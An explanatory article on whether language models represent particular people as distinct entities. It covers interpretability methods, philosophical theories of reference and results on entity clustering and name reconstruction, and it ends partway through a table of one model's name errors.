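# Do Language Models Internally Represent Specific Individuals as Distinct Entities?

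## How a language model reads a name, and how researchers look inside

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. Assistants like ChatGPT and Claude run on language models and can answer questions about particular people, such as where a politician grew up, what a physicist discovered, or which character in a pasted story is the tall one. When the network answers correctly, it may have formed an internal state that stands for one person and nobody else, or it may have reacted only to the name and to the kind of person who tends to have such a name.

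A model's answers alone often fit both accounts, so researchers examine the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer. They call this work mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys its methods. Most of this work concerns the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

### From a sentence to a prediction

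Before a language model processes the unfinished sentence "Barack Obama was born in", a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Before training, developers usually build that vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which, as *From Tokens to Words* (2024) explains, keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones. This example assumes five tokens: "Barack", "Obama", "was", "born" and "in".

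The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token. This list is the token's first hidden state, and a stack of layers revises it step by step. In Llama 2-7B, a small open model from Meta that many of the experiments use, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers and there are 32 layers, so five tokens pass through 160 revised hidden states before the model produces anything. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), and each part adds its result to what is already there. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update as a plain sum:

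hidden state after the layer = hidden state before it + attention output + MLP output

The running total is called the residual stream. Because each component adds its output to this total, a researcher can separate out what each one contributed.

Attention moves information between token positions, and each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel. A head computes a "query" from the current token's hidden state, and a "key" and a "value" from each token it can draw on. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's value the head copies into the current position. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) notes that heads can draw only on the current and earlier positions. In the name "Barack Obama", the hidden state at "Barack" therefore cannot contain anything about the surname that follows, and "Obama" is the earliest position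 at which the model has the full name.

The MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, passes each number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers in the long middle list are the neurons. Each active neuron adds its own fixed pattern to the hidden state, in proportion to how active it is. Barez and colleagues report that a single neuron often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so the claim that some neurons are specific to one person needs careful testing.

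After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final token, "in", to one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the model predicts well, "Honolulu" or "Hawaii" is among the most probable tokens. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next one. The model predicts the birthplace at "in", three positions after "Obama", so any information about him that it computed at his name has to reach "in" through attention.

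### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the prompt

The prompt "Barack Obama was born in" doesn't contain the birthplace, so the answer has to come from the model's weights, the matrices that are set during training and stay the same from one prompt to the next. Facts held in the weights are called stored knowledge. A prompt can also supply the fact itself. Given "Dana Whitfield comes from Leeds. Dana Whitfield comes from", attention can retrieve "Leeds" from a few tokens back, without any stored knowledge of Dana Whitfield. The two routes can produce identical text, and both are available when the prompt includes a famous person's biography. Experimenters studying stored knowledge therefore have to keep the answer out of the prompt, while invented characters are better for studying how a model follows a text.

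The kind of model used in an experiment also matters. A base model has only been trained to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers turn it into a chat model, an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests, through further training called post-training. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the two kinds across several model families. Post-training did not change where the models store facts, although it adapted existing representations of knowledge and developed new ones. The internal pattern for refusing a request differed between the two, and the base model's pattern transferred poorly to the chat model. So a finding about how a base model retrieves a person's birthplace has a fair chance of holding for the chat model built on it, but researchers probably need to study chat models directly to learn when a model declines to answer a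 question about an unfamiliar person.

### The tools

A linear probe is a classifier trained to read some property from a model's hidden states. It multiplies a hidden state by a set of learned weights, adds a constant and outputs a prediction. For instance, to test whether hidden states separate politicians from musicians, a researcher collects the hidden state at the last token of each of many people's names, trains the probe on some of the names and tests it on the rest.

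A high probe score can be misleading because a flexible enough classifier will find patterns in almost anything. Barez and colleagues recommend keeping the probe as simple as possible and training a second one on the same hidden states with randomly assigned labels. The gap between the two scores, which they call selectivity, is more informative than raw accuracy.

Activation patching replaces part of the model's internal state with the corresponding part from another run. A researcher might run the model on "Michelle Obama was born in", copy the hidden state at "Obama" from a middle layer, and paste it into the same place in the run on "Barack Obama was born in". If "Chicago" becomes more likely and "Honolulu" less likely, the pasted state contained information about which Obama the sentence is about, and the later layers used it. Because the surname token is the same in both runs, any difference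 at that position must have come from the first name through attention. Causal tracing, which has produced much of the evidence on where models retrieve facts, is a form of patching that starts by corrupting the name.

Ablation disables a component, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average value. If one neuron responds strongly to Obama's name, a researcher can ablate it and check whether "Honolulu" is still the model's top prediction.

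Steering adds a list of numbers, called a direction, to the hidden states while the model runs, scaled to control the strength of the effect. A common way to get a direction is to average the hidden states for two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found a direction for birth year. As they shifted the hidden states further along it, the model's answer for the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year changed from the correct 1902 to 1929, then 1957, then 1968.

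Unlike a probe or a steering direction, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require the researcher to know in advance what to look for. It is a second network that learns to reconstruct the language model's hidden states from components called features, with a penalty for using many at once. There are several times more features than entries in the hidden state, but only a few are active on any one token. Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature and try to identify what they have in common. For example, one feature might be active on mentions of Obama in many different sentences but not on mentions of other presidents. Labeling it an Obama feature is still a guess from examples. Features can also duplicate one another, and Barez and colleagues report that in a badly tuned autoencoder, between 10 and 50 percent of them hardly ever activate.

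### Information that is available and information that is used

Even if the politician probe works perfectly, it shows only that the hidden states contain enough information to tell politicians from musicians. Later layers may never use that information, or the probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with being a politician. Showing that the model uses the information requires an intervention (patching, ablation or steering), and this applies to every probe result that follows.

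Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, show that probing and patching can give very different results. They gave the open model Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight fictional characters, each implying one trait. While the model was processing one character, a probe could still read the previous character's trait from the hidden states. Then, using short lists of the form "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", they patched hidden states from a version in which Alice was tall into a version in which she was funny. Patching Alice's own tokens led the model to report a tall character in the list. Patching Bob's tokens had almost no effect, although the probing result suggests that Alice's trait could be read there too.

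The information about Alice in Bob's tokens affects some answers. When the question was "Who came after Alice?", patching the tokens of the characters who followed her changed the answer. A claim that a model uses some piece of information is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task.

Interventions have weaknesses too. If an ablation changes nothing, the ablated part may still normally contribute to the answer, because the model may have a second way to produce it. The ablation may also have been incomplete or have damaged something else. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector that works may push the output through a pathway the model does not normally use. Its success therefore shows that the vector can influence the output, but not how the model usually produces it. A failed probe does not prove that information is absent, because the information may be in a form too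 complicated for a simple classifier to detect.

### Putting a name together from its pieces

Tokenizers split most names into more pieces than "Barack Obama", and without regard to meaning. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "Hawaii" in two and the lower-case "hawaii" in four. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, counted tokens in a standard collection of labelled names of people, places and organisations. With the tokenizer of the Pythia models, 87 percent of the mentions took two or more tokens; the median was three and the longest had about a dozen. In their example, "Mandelbrot" becomes "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t". If the model represents the mathematician anywhere in that name, the natural place to look is the hidden state at the last token, "t".

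The reason is that a model processing one token can attend only to that token and earlier ones. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, point out that a model cannot add facts about Seattle at "Space", because the next word might be "Needle", "Jam" or "Station". There are exceptions, since after "The E" and "iff" a model may already have enough information to identify the Eiffel Tower.

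Feucht and colleagues also found a sign that models combine the tokens of a name into a single representation. They trained probes to recover the current token and its neighbours from a hidden state, then applied them to subjects about which Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b answered correctly. The probes did well on most tokens, but at the last token of a subject's name their accuracy collapsed within the early layers, both for that token and for the earlier tokens of the name. They suggest that the model overwrites information about the individual tokens with a representation of the whole name. This fits the data, but it is inferred from what the probes can no longer recover, and the test covered only subjects the models had facts about.

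How a model combines the pieces of an ordinary word is now fairly clear. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took words that have their own token, split them artificially, and measured how closely the hidden state at the last piece came to match the one for the intact word. Some splits work much better than others. Llama 2-7B reconstructs "poor" well from "po" and "or", but "error" badly from "err" and "or". When Busigin and Pinter patched the attention output in the model's second layer from successful runs into failed runs that ended in the same piece, they closed 53 percent of the gap to the successful word. For pairs that shared their first piece instead, such as "folder" and "food", the same patch did almost nothing, while patching the MLP output closed 53 percent. So attention brings a signal from the earlier piece, and the MLP block combines it with the last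 piece. Attention and the MLP block played these same roles in all twelve models tested, within the first one to ten layers.

The model can also fail to assemble a word from its pieces. When "advanced" was split into "advance" and "d", the model continued as if the "d" began a new word, with "raft" among its predictions. The same could plausibly happen with a rare surname split into awkward pieces, but the method cannot check this because it needs a single-token version for comparison, which most names don't have.

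Morand and colleagues tested how much of a name can be recovered from the hidden state at its last token. They fed that state alone back into the model with a learned cue to write out the name, and counted exact matches. The best models, none larger than 7 billion parameters, reproduced up to 65 percent of the names. The best model reproduced only 9 percent of random three-token sequences, so the ability is fairly specific to names. The models reproduced frequent names more often than rare ones, and frequency mattered more than length. When the model could also see the original sentence and copy from it, the share of names reproduced rose to 93 percent.

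For less common names, the last token often does not hold the full spelling, but the model can retrieve the rest from the earlier tokens when needed. Averaging the hidden states over the whole name recovers the spelling better but loses some of the model's information about the thing named. In a test with landmarks, Morand and colleagues found it harder to identify the right country from the averaged state than from the last token alone. The last token is still the better place to look for information about who somebody is, though anything missing there may be a token or two earlier.

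## What would count as representing a particular person

After a model processes "Michael Jordan", the hidden state at the last token could hold any of several things, only one of which is a representation of a person. The name is a useful example because two well-known people share it, the basketball player who was on the Chicago Bulls and Michael I. Jordan, a statistician and machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, whose middle initial people often drop.

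### Four things a name could produce

At a minimum, the model could hold a record of the string "Michael Jordan". This record is enough to repeat the name correctly later in the text, but it is the same for both men with that name.

The model could also represent a type of person, such as "male athlete, probably American". First names correlate with sex, age and country, so a model can infer a type even from a name that never occurred in its training text. Guesses based on the type will often be right, so they are easy to mistake for knowledge of the particular person.

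A set of descriptions, such as "played for the Bulls", "won six championships" and "has a line of Nike shoes", is more specific. Even if only one man fits all three, the set would describe a second man equally well if he fit them too.

A representation of one individual would be a pattern to which such descriptions attach, and it would still stand for the same person if some of them turned out to be false. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) illustrates the difference with an imaginary credit-scoring program. The program takes in a lot of data about a customer called Lucie, and the bank reads the output as "Lucie is high risk". On one analysis, the output means only that something with all the properties in collection C is high risk, and the people at the bank add that Lucie has those properties. If part of C came from another customer's records, it is unclear whom the output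 is about.

(A signal that a name is familiar is something else again, since any famous name could set it off.)

### Five tests

One basic test is whether the model distinguishes between people who share a name. A researcher would compare the hidden states at "Jordan" in phrases like "The Bulls guard Michael Jordan" and "The Berkeley statistician Michael Jordan", using many different descriptions of each man. The description has to come before the name because the hidden state at "Jordan" cannot reflect later words. The model passes if the states form two groups that match the two men. However, a model that represents only "athlete" or "academic" would also pass without representing either man, so a stricter test needs namesakes in the same profession, such as two statisticians.

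Different names for one person should also produce the same internal state, or nearly the same. The player Michael Jordan is also called "MJ" and "His Airness", and the statistician Michael Jordan is also called "M. I. Jordan". A model passes if the player's names produce states closer to one another than to the states for his teammate Scottie Pippen. The comparison with Pippen is essential, because a model that represented only "Bulls player of the 1990s" would produce similar states for all of Jordan's names, but also for Pippen's. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) measure both this problem, which they call mention variability, and the problem of different people sharing a name, which they call mention ambiguity.

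A representation of a particular person should also be stable across contexts. Michael Jordan the basketball player also spent a season in minor-league baseball and later owned a basketball team. The hidden states at his name will differ across these contexts whatever the model represents, because the model also uses them to predict the next word, but some component that identifies him has to stay the same. A probe trained to identify him in match reports should still identify him in business news. If it can't, it probably learned the topic. A sentence that begins "After his weekly basketball game, the Berkeley statistician Michael Jordan" is a good test because the topic suggests the player but the name refers to someone else. If the hidden state at "Jordan" falls among the player's, the model has followed the topic instead of identifying the person.

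None of this shows that the model uses the state, so a further requirement is that the model's answers about the person causally depend on it. One test is to run the model on "The Berkeley statistician Michael Jordan was born in" and patch in the state at "Jordan" from the sentence about the Bulls guard. The model passes if "Brooklyn" becomes the likely answer and its answers about his employer, university and colleagues also change to the player's. If only the occupation changes, the state encoded only a type of person. A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because later tokens can still attend directly to "Berkeley" and "statistician", which lets the model identify the man without the patched state.

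Finally, new information about the person should attach to the same representation. Suppose a researcher adds to the prompt that the Berkeley statistician Michael Jordan has bought a house in Lisbon, then asks separately where M. I. Jordan and the former Bulls guard have bought houses. The model passes if it answers Lisbon only for the statistician. If it answers Lisbon for both, the information attached to the string "Michael Jordan". If it answers Lisbon for neither, the information probably stayed with the wording of the original sentence. A researcher can also add the new fact through further training instead of the prompt, but that tests stored knowledge.

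A stricter version of the update test is to tell the model that somebody else wrote all the papers the statistician is famous for. If the model represents an individual, it should stop attributing the papers to him but keep his employer and birthplace. If it has only a bundle of facts centered on the papers, its use of "Michael Jordan" should shift towards whoever did write them, or its answers should become inconsistent.

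| | Record of the string | Type | Bundle of descriptions | One individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps namesakes apart | No | Only if they differ in type | If their descriptions differ | Yes |
| Unites one person's names | No | Yes, along with everyone else of that type | If the names call up the same descriptions | Yes |
| Stays stable across contexts | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
| Answers depend on it | Yes, but alike for both namesakes | Only answers that follow from the type | Yes | Yes |
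| New information attaches | To every bearer of the name | To nobody in particular | To whoever fits the descriptions | To the person, even after a correction |

A rich bundle of descriptions would pass nearly every test for a famous person, because the descriptions fit nobody else. Only the harsh update test clearly distinguishes such a bundle from a representation of an individual. Most evidence that a model "represents Obama" is therefore compatible with the model having only a very good bundle of descriptions.

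### Two hard cases

Suppose a land surveyor appears in exactly one training document, a local newspaper article. The model may have kept only her name and a type, or it may have kept a single fact about her. Researchers would have to write any aliases or varied contexts they wanted to test. A correct answer to the one possible question would be little evidence that the model represents her as a particular person, because a direct link from her name to the fact would produce the same answer.

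An invented person with an ordinary name raises the opposite problem. The name "Laura Bennett" alone gives the model a string, a type and perhaps some information about real women with that name. But after a page of fiction about a vet called Laura Bennett, the model could have a temporary state that passes every test within the story. The state might distinguish her from a second Laura Bennett, link "Laura" with "the vet", and update when she moves. Since she does not exist, the tests can show that a model treats a set of mentions as referring to one individual, but not that its state refers to a real person.

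### Could such a state be about anyone?

Philosophers call the relation between a name and its bearer reference, and they disagree about what makes a name refer to its bearer. One of the main positions is descriptivism, associated with Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. It holds that a speaker associates a description with a name, and that the name refers to whatever uniquely fits the description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) gives an example in which someone says "Boris likes to party", a listener asks which Boris, and the speaker answers "the former Prime Minister". If descriptivism is right, a language model needs only a bundle of descriptions to refer to someone, and it can get one from text. But a model whose only description of the woman in the newspaper is "a surveyor" cannot refer to her, because that description fits many people.

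Saul Kripke disputed the premise that a description must single somebody out. Many people know only that Richard Feynman was a physicist, which is true of thousands of others, but they still refer to him when they ask who Feynman is. Kripke also argued that names and descriptions behave differently. If David Cameron had never called the Brexit referendum, he would still have been David Cameron, but he would not have been the prime minister who called it. In the causal theory that Kripke and others proposed instead, someone first gives a person the name. Later speakers pick it up from earlier ones and use it to refer to the same person, without needing a description that identifies the bearer.

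The best descriptivist answer is to include in the description the chain through which the name reached the speaker. David Lewis suggested that a speaker thinks of Aristotle as "the one I have heard of under the name of Aristotle", which even the least informed speaker can do. Recanati (2009), in *Singular Thought*, develops the most sophisticated version of this view he can, then objects that people use names perfectly well without thinking about how the names reached them. He allows that this point may still be unsettled. The descriptivist answer has another problem when applied to language models, because it is far from clear what would count as a model holding the description "the person my training text calls Aristotle".

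### Mental files

Recanati's own account, which uses mental files, comes closest to the idea of an individual representation. A file collects what a thinker takes to be true of one object. His file on Mont Blanc includes "called Mont Blanc", "4000 metres high" and "the tallest mountain in Europe". The file is about the object the information came from, whether or not the entries are true of it. A person can also have two files on one object without knowing it, for example if they look at Mont Blanc, fail to recognize it, and decide it must be lower than Mont Blanc.

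A model could fail the alias test and still represent the person. If it produced unrelated states for "MJ" and "Michael Jordan", it would have failed to connect the player's two names, but each state could still be about him.

Cappelen and Dever adapt files to AI systems using the philosopher Gareth Evans's idea that a file refers to the dominant source of the information in it. In Evans's example, a young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village, and many years later the villagers mistake a newcomer for him. At first "Turnip" still refers to the man who left, but as the villagers learn more about the newcomer, the name gradually comes to refer to the newcomer instead. Similarly, a model might have a single store of facts for both Michael Jordans, with nine-tenths of it from sports pages. By Evans's criterion, the store would probably be about the basketball player and would contain the false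 information that he publishes on statistics. If half the information came from each man, there might be no answer to which of them the store is about.

Cappelen and Dever accept that what counts as dominant depends partly on what interpreters care about, so inspecting the network alone could not settle whom a file is about. A critic could fairly call that a serious drawback. Cappelen and Dever also endorse the philosopher Aiden Gray's complaint that file theorists never explain what it is for a name to "label" a file. Interpretability research might help explain this, because in a language model the label would be whatever computation leads from the tokens of the name to the stored facts.

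The idea of mental files has to be extended to cover people who do not exist. *Empty Singular Terms in the Mental-File Framework* describes "indexed" files, which are files in one person's mind that stand for someone else's file. By analogy, a model's state for Laura Bennett might stand for the file that the story's author pretends to have.

### Do a model's words refer?

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply the causal theory to language models. Their example is Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and that sentence is false: it credits Peano with proving that arithmetic is incomplete, which Kurt Gödel did. When Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano. The argument then goes roughly like this:

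1. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, although his only substantive belief about Peano is wrong and fits Gödel.
2. It refers because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the word goes back to Peano.
3. The text that a language model trains on has the same history.
4. So if the model belongs to that community too, its word "Peano" refers to Peano.

They leave open whether models belong, but they argue that the obvious reasons for excluding them are weak. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) contains a similar argument about a thinker with access only to language. This thinker's concept of Obama arises partly from the word "Obama", which itself arises partly from the man.

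Luke is a person in the same position as a model trained on one document about the surveyor. On Mandelkern and Linzen's view, the model's use of her name could refer to her even if nothing inside the model distinguished her from other surveyors. Reference requires little on this view, so it is almost no evidence about internal representation.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a causal history is not enough on Kripke's account. Whoever learns a name must also intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they got it from, and it is doubtful that models have intentions. A causal history also can't explain why "water" refers to H<sub>2</sub>O and not to oxygen, since every chain that leads from the word back to one leads back to the other. Names raise a similar problem, because the string "Michael Jordan" in the training text traces back to both men.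 Mandelkern and Linzen could answer that these are two names with one spelling, which is how Kripke treats a pet named after Napoleon. But Kripke separates the two uses by the speaker's intention, and whether models have intentions is the point in dispute. Ostertag accepts that nothing in principle prevents models from referring if they have such intentions, or if reference never needed them.

Baggio and Murphy raise a more basic objection in *On the referential capacity of language models*. They argue that referring is something people do with words, not something words do themselves, and that it requires an intention to communicate, which models cannot form.

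Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, focus on a model's internal states rather than its words, and on whether learning selected those states because they carry information that guides successful behavior. They think training on prediction may select such states in some domains. The experiments bear most directly on this position, because patching can show that a state guides the model's answers. Showing that the state exists for that reason requires further evidence about training.

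### Libraries, librarians and Marion Starlight

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) first defends the view that language models are like libraries, which contain millions of references to people but have no beliefs about them. The defense relies on derivative reference, as when a photocopy of the word "Shakespeare" refers to Shakespeare because the original did, even if the copier ran by accident. On this view, a model in effect copies words from its training text, and it reliably arranges them into intelligible sentences because the sentences it trained on were intelligible. So a new sentence such as "Barack Obama was born in 1564" can be false and still be about Obama, even if the model has no beliefs.

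Lederman and Mahowald then give a case that copying does not explain. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up a new name, and state true facts under that name. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety, became increasingly paranoid, and died in the reaction that ended the Reign of Terror. They take this to be Robespierre. Presumably no training text uses that name for him, so its reference can't have been copied from earlier uses.

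A defender of the library view could look for the missing reference in human intentions, and they consider four places to find them:

- The people who rated the model's answers in later training. But models without that training could probably do the task too.
- The model's creators. But a team might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and its output would seem no less meaningful.
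- The user who wrote the prompt. But a random process could have produced the same prompt.
- The reader. They find this the most promising option, though it has trouble explaining why a sentence that the wind happens to form in sand is meaningless, when a reader could understand it equally well.

They argue that the simpler explanation is that the model intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationism holds that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behavior well, so on that view this is evidence that the model has some. A defender of the library view can still deny that the invented name refers to anyone, but would then have to call apparently meaningful text meaningless.

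The example is also weaker evidence than it looks that the model represented one particular man. Marion Starlight wrote a famous pamphlet for the rights of the third estate, which sounds more like the Abbé Sieyès than Robespierre. The model may have represented Robespierre and got a detail wrong, or it may have made up a plausible revolutionary as it generated the text. In an open model, a researcher could check whether the internal state at "Starlight" comes to resemble the state at "Robespierre", and whether patching one into the other leaves the model's answers unchanged.

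### What researchers can test without settling the dispute

A researcher can run all five tests without deciding whether language models refer to people. Humans wrote or labeled the sentences, and a sportswriter's "Michael Jordan" clearly refers to the basketball player. The researcher can use those labels to sort the hidden states by person, compare contexts and aliases, and score the answers after a patch. The ordinary update test doesn't require settling the question either, because the experimenter chooses whom the new information is about.

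When a model has mixed up its information about two people, we can no longer stay neutral about what makes a store of facts a record of one of them. Without a view on that, we can't say whether the store is a mostly correct record of one Jordan or a badly corrupted record of the other. The same problem applies to the model's output. Baggio and Murphy concede that if "Peano" in a biography written by a model referred to nobody, no one could call the biography's accurate parts true or its errors false.

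## Whether hidden states separate people and unite their mentions

Sakata and colleagues tested whether hidden states separate entities that share a name and group together different names for the same entity. They used ZELDA, a dataset in which each mention is labeled with the entity it refers to. After filtering, it had 164,516 sentences about 7,877 people, places, teams and other entities. They tested GPT-2, Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 13B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, which are all small and old by current standards.

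They took the hidden state at the last token of each mention. The words that show which Jordan a sentence is about often come after the name, so the hidden state at the name can't reflect them. To get around this, they gave the model every sentence twice and took the state from the second copy. In "Alice went to Paris. Alice went to Paris", the state at the second "Alice" can include information from the whole sentence.

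### How hard a name is

They measured a name's ambiguity as the entropy of the entities it refers to:

H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log p<sub>i</sub>

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the share of the name's mentions that refer to entity i. Suppose "Michael Jordan" occurs ten times, eight times referring to the basketball player and twice to the statistician. With natural logarithms, H = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 0.50. An even split would give 0.69, and a name with one bearer would give 0.

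Variability measures how different an entity's names look. For each pair of names, they counted the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, and divided by the length of the longer name. The average over all pairs is the entity's variability. For three of the player's names:

- "Jordan" to "Michael Jordan" takes 8 edits, and 8/14 = 0.57.
- "MJ" to "Michael Jordan" takes 12 edits, and 12/14 = 0.86.
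- "MJ" to "Jordan" takes 6 edits, and 6/6 = 1.

The average is 0.81, which is high.

### Purity and inverse purity

To score a model, they averaged the hidden states of each entity's mentions, then grouped the mentions into clusters by assigning each one to the nearest average. Purity is the share of mentions that belong to the most common entity in their cluster. Inverse purity is the share of mentions that are in their own entity's cluster.

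In the example of the ten Jordans, suppose five of the player's eight mentions are nearest his own average, while the other three and both of the statistician's are nearest the statistician's average. This gives two clusters of five mentions each. Purity is (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8 and inverse purity is (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7, so F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.7 / (0.8 + 0.7), or about 0.75. This score is slightly too high, because purity counts the player's three mentions in the statistician's cluster as correct.

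With this method, even random numbers get an F1 of 0.99 in 4,096 dimensions. Each mention is included in its own entity's average, so it starts out slightly closer to that average than to the others, and in thousands of dimensions this small advantage is enough to match almost every mention to the right entity. In 20 dimensions, random numbers get only 0.01. Sakata and colleagues therefore compressed the hidden states to 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which uses the entity labels to find directions that separate entities. Llama-2 7B still scored 0.91, so the information that separates entities takes up very little of the hidden state.

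### What the models scored

They plotted F1 against difficulty and took the area under the curve, which is roughly the average F1 across names from easy to hard. The table gives each model's best layer.

| | Ambiguous names | Varied names |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers, new for each mention | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Random numbers, fixed for each name | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| FastText word vectors | 0.35 | 0.61 |
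| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.83 |

FastText gives each word one fixed vector, learned from the words that appear near it in text, so every "Michael Jordan" gets the same vector. The baseline that assigns fixed random numbers to each name also represents every mention of that name identically. Both do badly on ambiguous names, which rules out the idea that the models' states encode only the name.

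Fresh random numbers score 0.67 on the ambiguity test, which is a bigger problem. The test compares only entities that share a name, and there are usually just a few of them, so including a mention in its own entity's average raises the score considerably. The models should therefore be compared with a baseline of about 0.67, not zero.

On varied names, chance performance is close to zero, and FastText is the stronger baseline. GPT-2 barely beats FastText, but the four larger models clearly beat it. They still do poorly when variability exceeds 0.8. The basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés, is in that range, and Llama-2 7B got an F1 of only 0.5 on it. Michael Jordan, with the three names above, would also be in that range. Over the whole dataset, where most names are easy, FastText's F1 was already 0.85, compared with 0.91 for Llama-2 7B.

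The two problems show different patterns across layers. For ambiguous names, Llama-2 7B's score rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.81 after it, then to 0.87 at layer 8. For varied names, the score rose from 0.29 to 0.78 over about three layers and peaked at 0.82 around layer 7. It then fell to 0.64 by the last layer, perhaps because the late layers mainly serve to predict the next word.

### What else could separate the clusters

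One layer of attention can copy in some words from the rest of the sentence, but that seems like very little computation for working out who somebody is. The states may be separating the two Jordans by topic alone.

Topic is known to work well for telling apart people who share a name, and earlier programs did this without needing anything like a representation of a person. In 2007 Artiles, Gonzalo and Sekine organised a competition in which programs sorted web pages mentioning an ambiguous name according to which person each page was about. *Personal name resolution of web people search* reports strong evidence that pages can be grouped by person simply by matching their terms, and *High Performance Clustering for Web Person Name* improved on other systems by adding topic information.

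None of the baselines in the table tests this, because all three ignore the surrounding sentence. A useful baseline would average the word vectors of the whole sentence and put the result through the same procedure. Showing the sentence twice makes the problem worse, because the hidden state at the second mention can then reflect the topic of words that come after the name. The scores also then describe a model that has already processed the sentence, whereas a model normally processes a name without having seen the sentence before.

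LDA can also find groups in noise, because it uses the labels. In *Applying univariate vs. multivariate statistics to investigate therapeutic efficacy in (pre)clinical trials*, LDA showed a false treatment effect in 387 of 1,000 simulated datasets with five measurements per group. *So you think you can PLS-DA?* found that a related method perfectly separated randomly labelled points once there were twice as many features as samples. Sakata and colleagues had about 40 sentences for each of Llama-2 7B's 4,096 dimensions, so noise alone probably explains little of their result. Their linear probe also reached an F1 of about 0.9 on a held-out fifth of the data, although its inputs were states that LDA had already compressed.

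The baselines only partly help here. The FastText vectors also went through LDA, so that comparison is fair. The fresh random numbers skipped LDA because the researchers generated them directly in 20 dimensions. The bigger issue is that LDA keeps whatever an entity's mentions have in common, including their topic.

A model can also pass the test by distinguishing types of entity rather than individuals. "Oxford" in this dataset can be the city, the university, a town in Mississippi or a parliamentary constituency, and a model that distinguishes only towns from universities would separate many of these mentions correctly. There are no separate scores for people, or for two people in the same profession. The dataset also leaves out entities with fewer than five mentions, so it would not include the land surveyor from the local newspaper. Sakata and colleagues add that their test can't detect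 whether a model confuses Barack and Michelle Obama unless both are in the data.

### Asking the model whom a state names

In another test from the same paper, Sakata and colleagues asked Llama-2 13B "Does X refer to A or B?", where A and B were entities, and patched the hidden state of a mention into the position of X. The wrong option was the entity whose hidden states were closest to those of the correct one. For Tesla, the car maker, the wrong option was Nissan, so knowing only that X was a car maker would not have been enough to choose between them.

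With states from the early layers, the model chose correctly about 74 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. This is the best evidence in the paper that the model can use what the clusters contain. But a state at "San Diego" also carries information about the words "San Diego", and the model could match those to the option spelled the same way. The worked examples in the prompt encourage this. In one, the options for "Michael Jordan" are Spain and Michael Jordan. Restricting the test to ambiguous names would have removed this shortcut. The model did answer more accurately for entities with better-separated states, but the correlation was only 0.18.

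They also checked whether the model completes sentences the same way under an organisation's different names, for example "[X] was founded in". For 20 organisations with similar-looking names, an average of 71 percent of the completions agreed with the most common one. For 20 with very different names it was 39 percent. The inconsistent answers were often close, though: Holy Cross Brothers got 1847 and Brothers of Holy Cross got 1845. That looks like knowledge of roughly what kind of organisation it is and when it arose, without a firm link to one organisation. (Whether facts about a person survive a change of name is a question for later.)

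### Writing out a name from one hidden state

Morand and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, reconstructing names from hidden states. Their models reconstructed names far better than random three-token sequences. Even when the model could see the original sentence and only had to copy, it reproduced 93 percent of names but at most 19 percent of random sequences. Copying three arbitrary tokens should be no harder than copying three that form a name, so the models evidently treat names as units.

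A model can detect that "Kim Pan Keun" is a name without storing any facts about the man. *ToMMeR (2025)* describes a small probe that finds where mentions begin and end using only a model's early layers. It found 93 percent of mentions across 13 test sets.

The mistakes are more revealing than the successes. These are some of the names that the model Phi-2 failed to reproduce, with what it wrote instead:

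| Name in the text | Name the model wrote |
|---|---|
| Roberto Mancini | Carlo Mazzone |
| Kim Pan Keun | Lee Dong-kook |
| Ole Einar Bjorndalen | Bjorn Dæhlie |
| Guenther Huber | Peter Huber |
| Major | John Major |
| Rangoon | Yangon |

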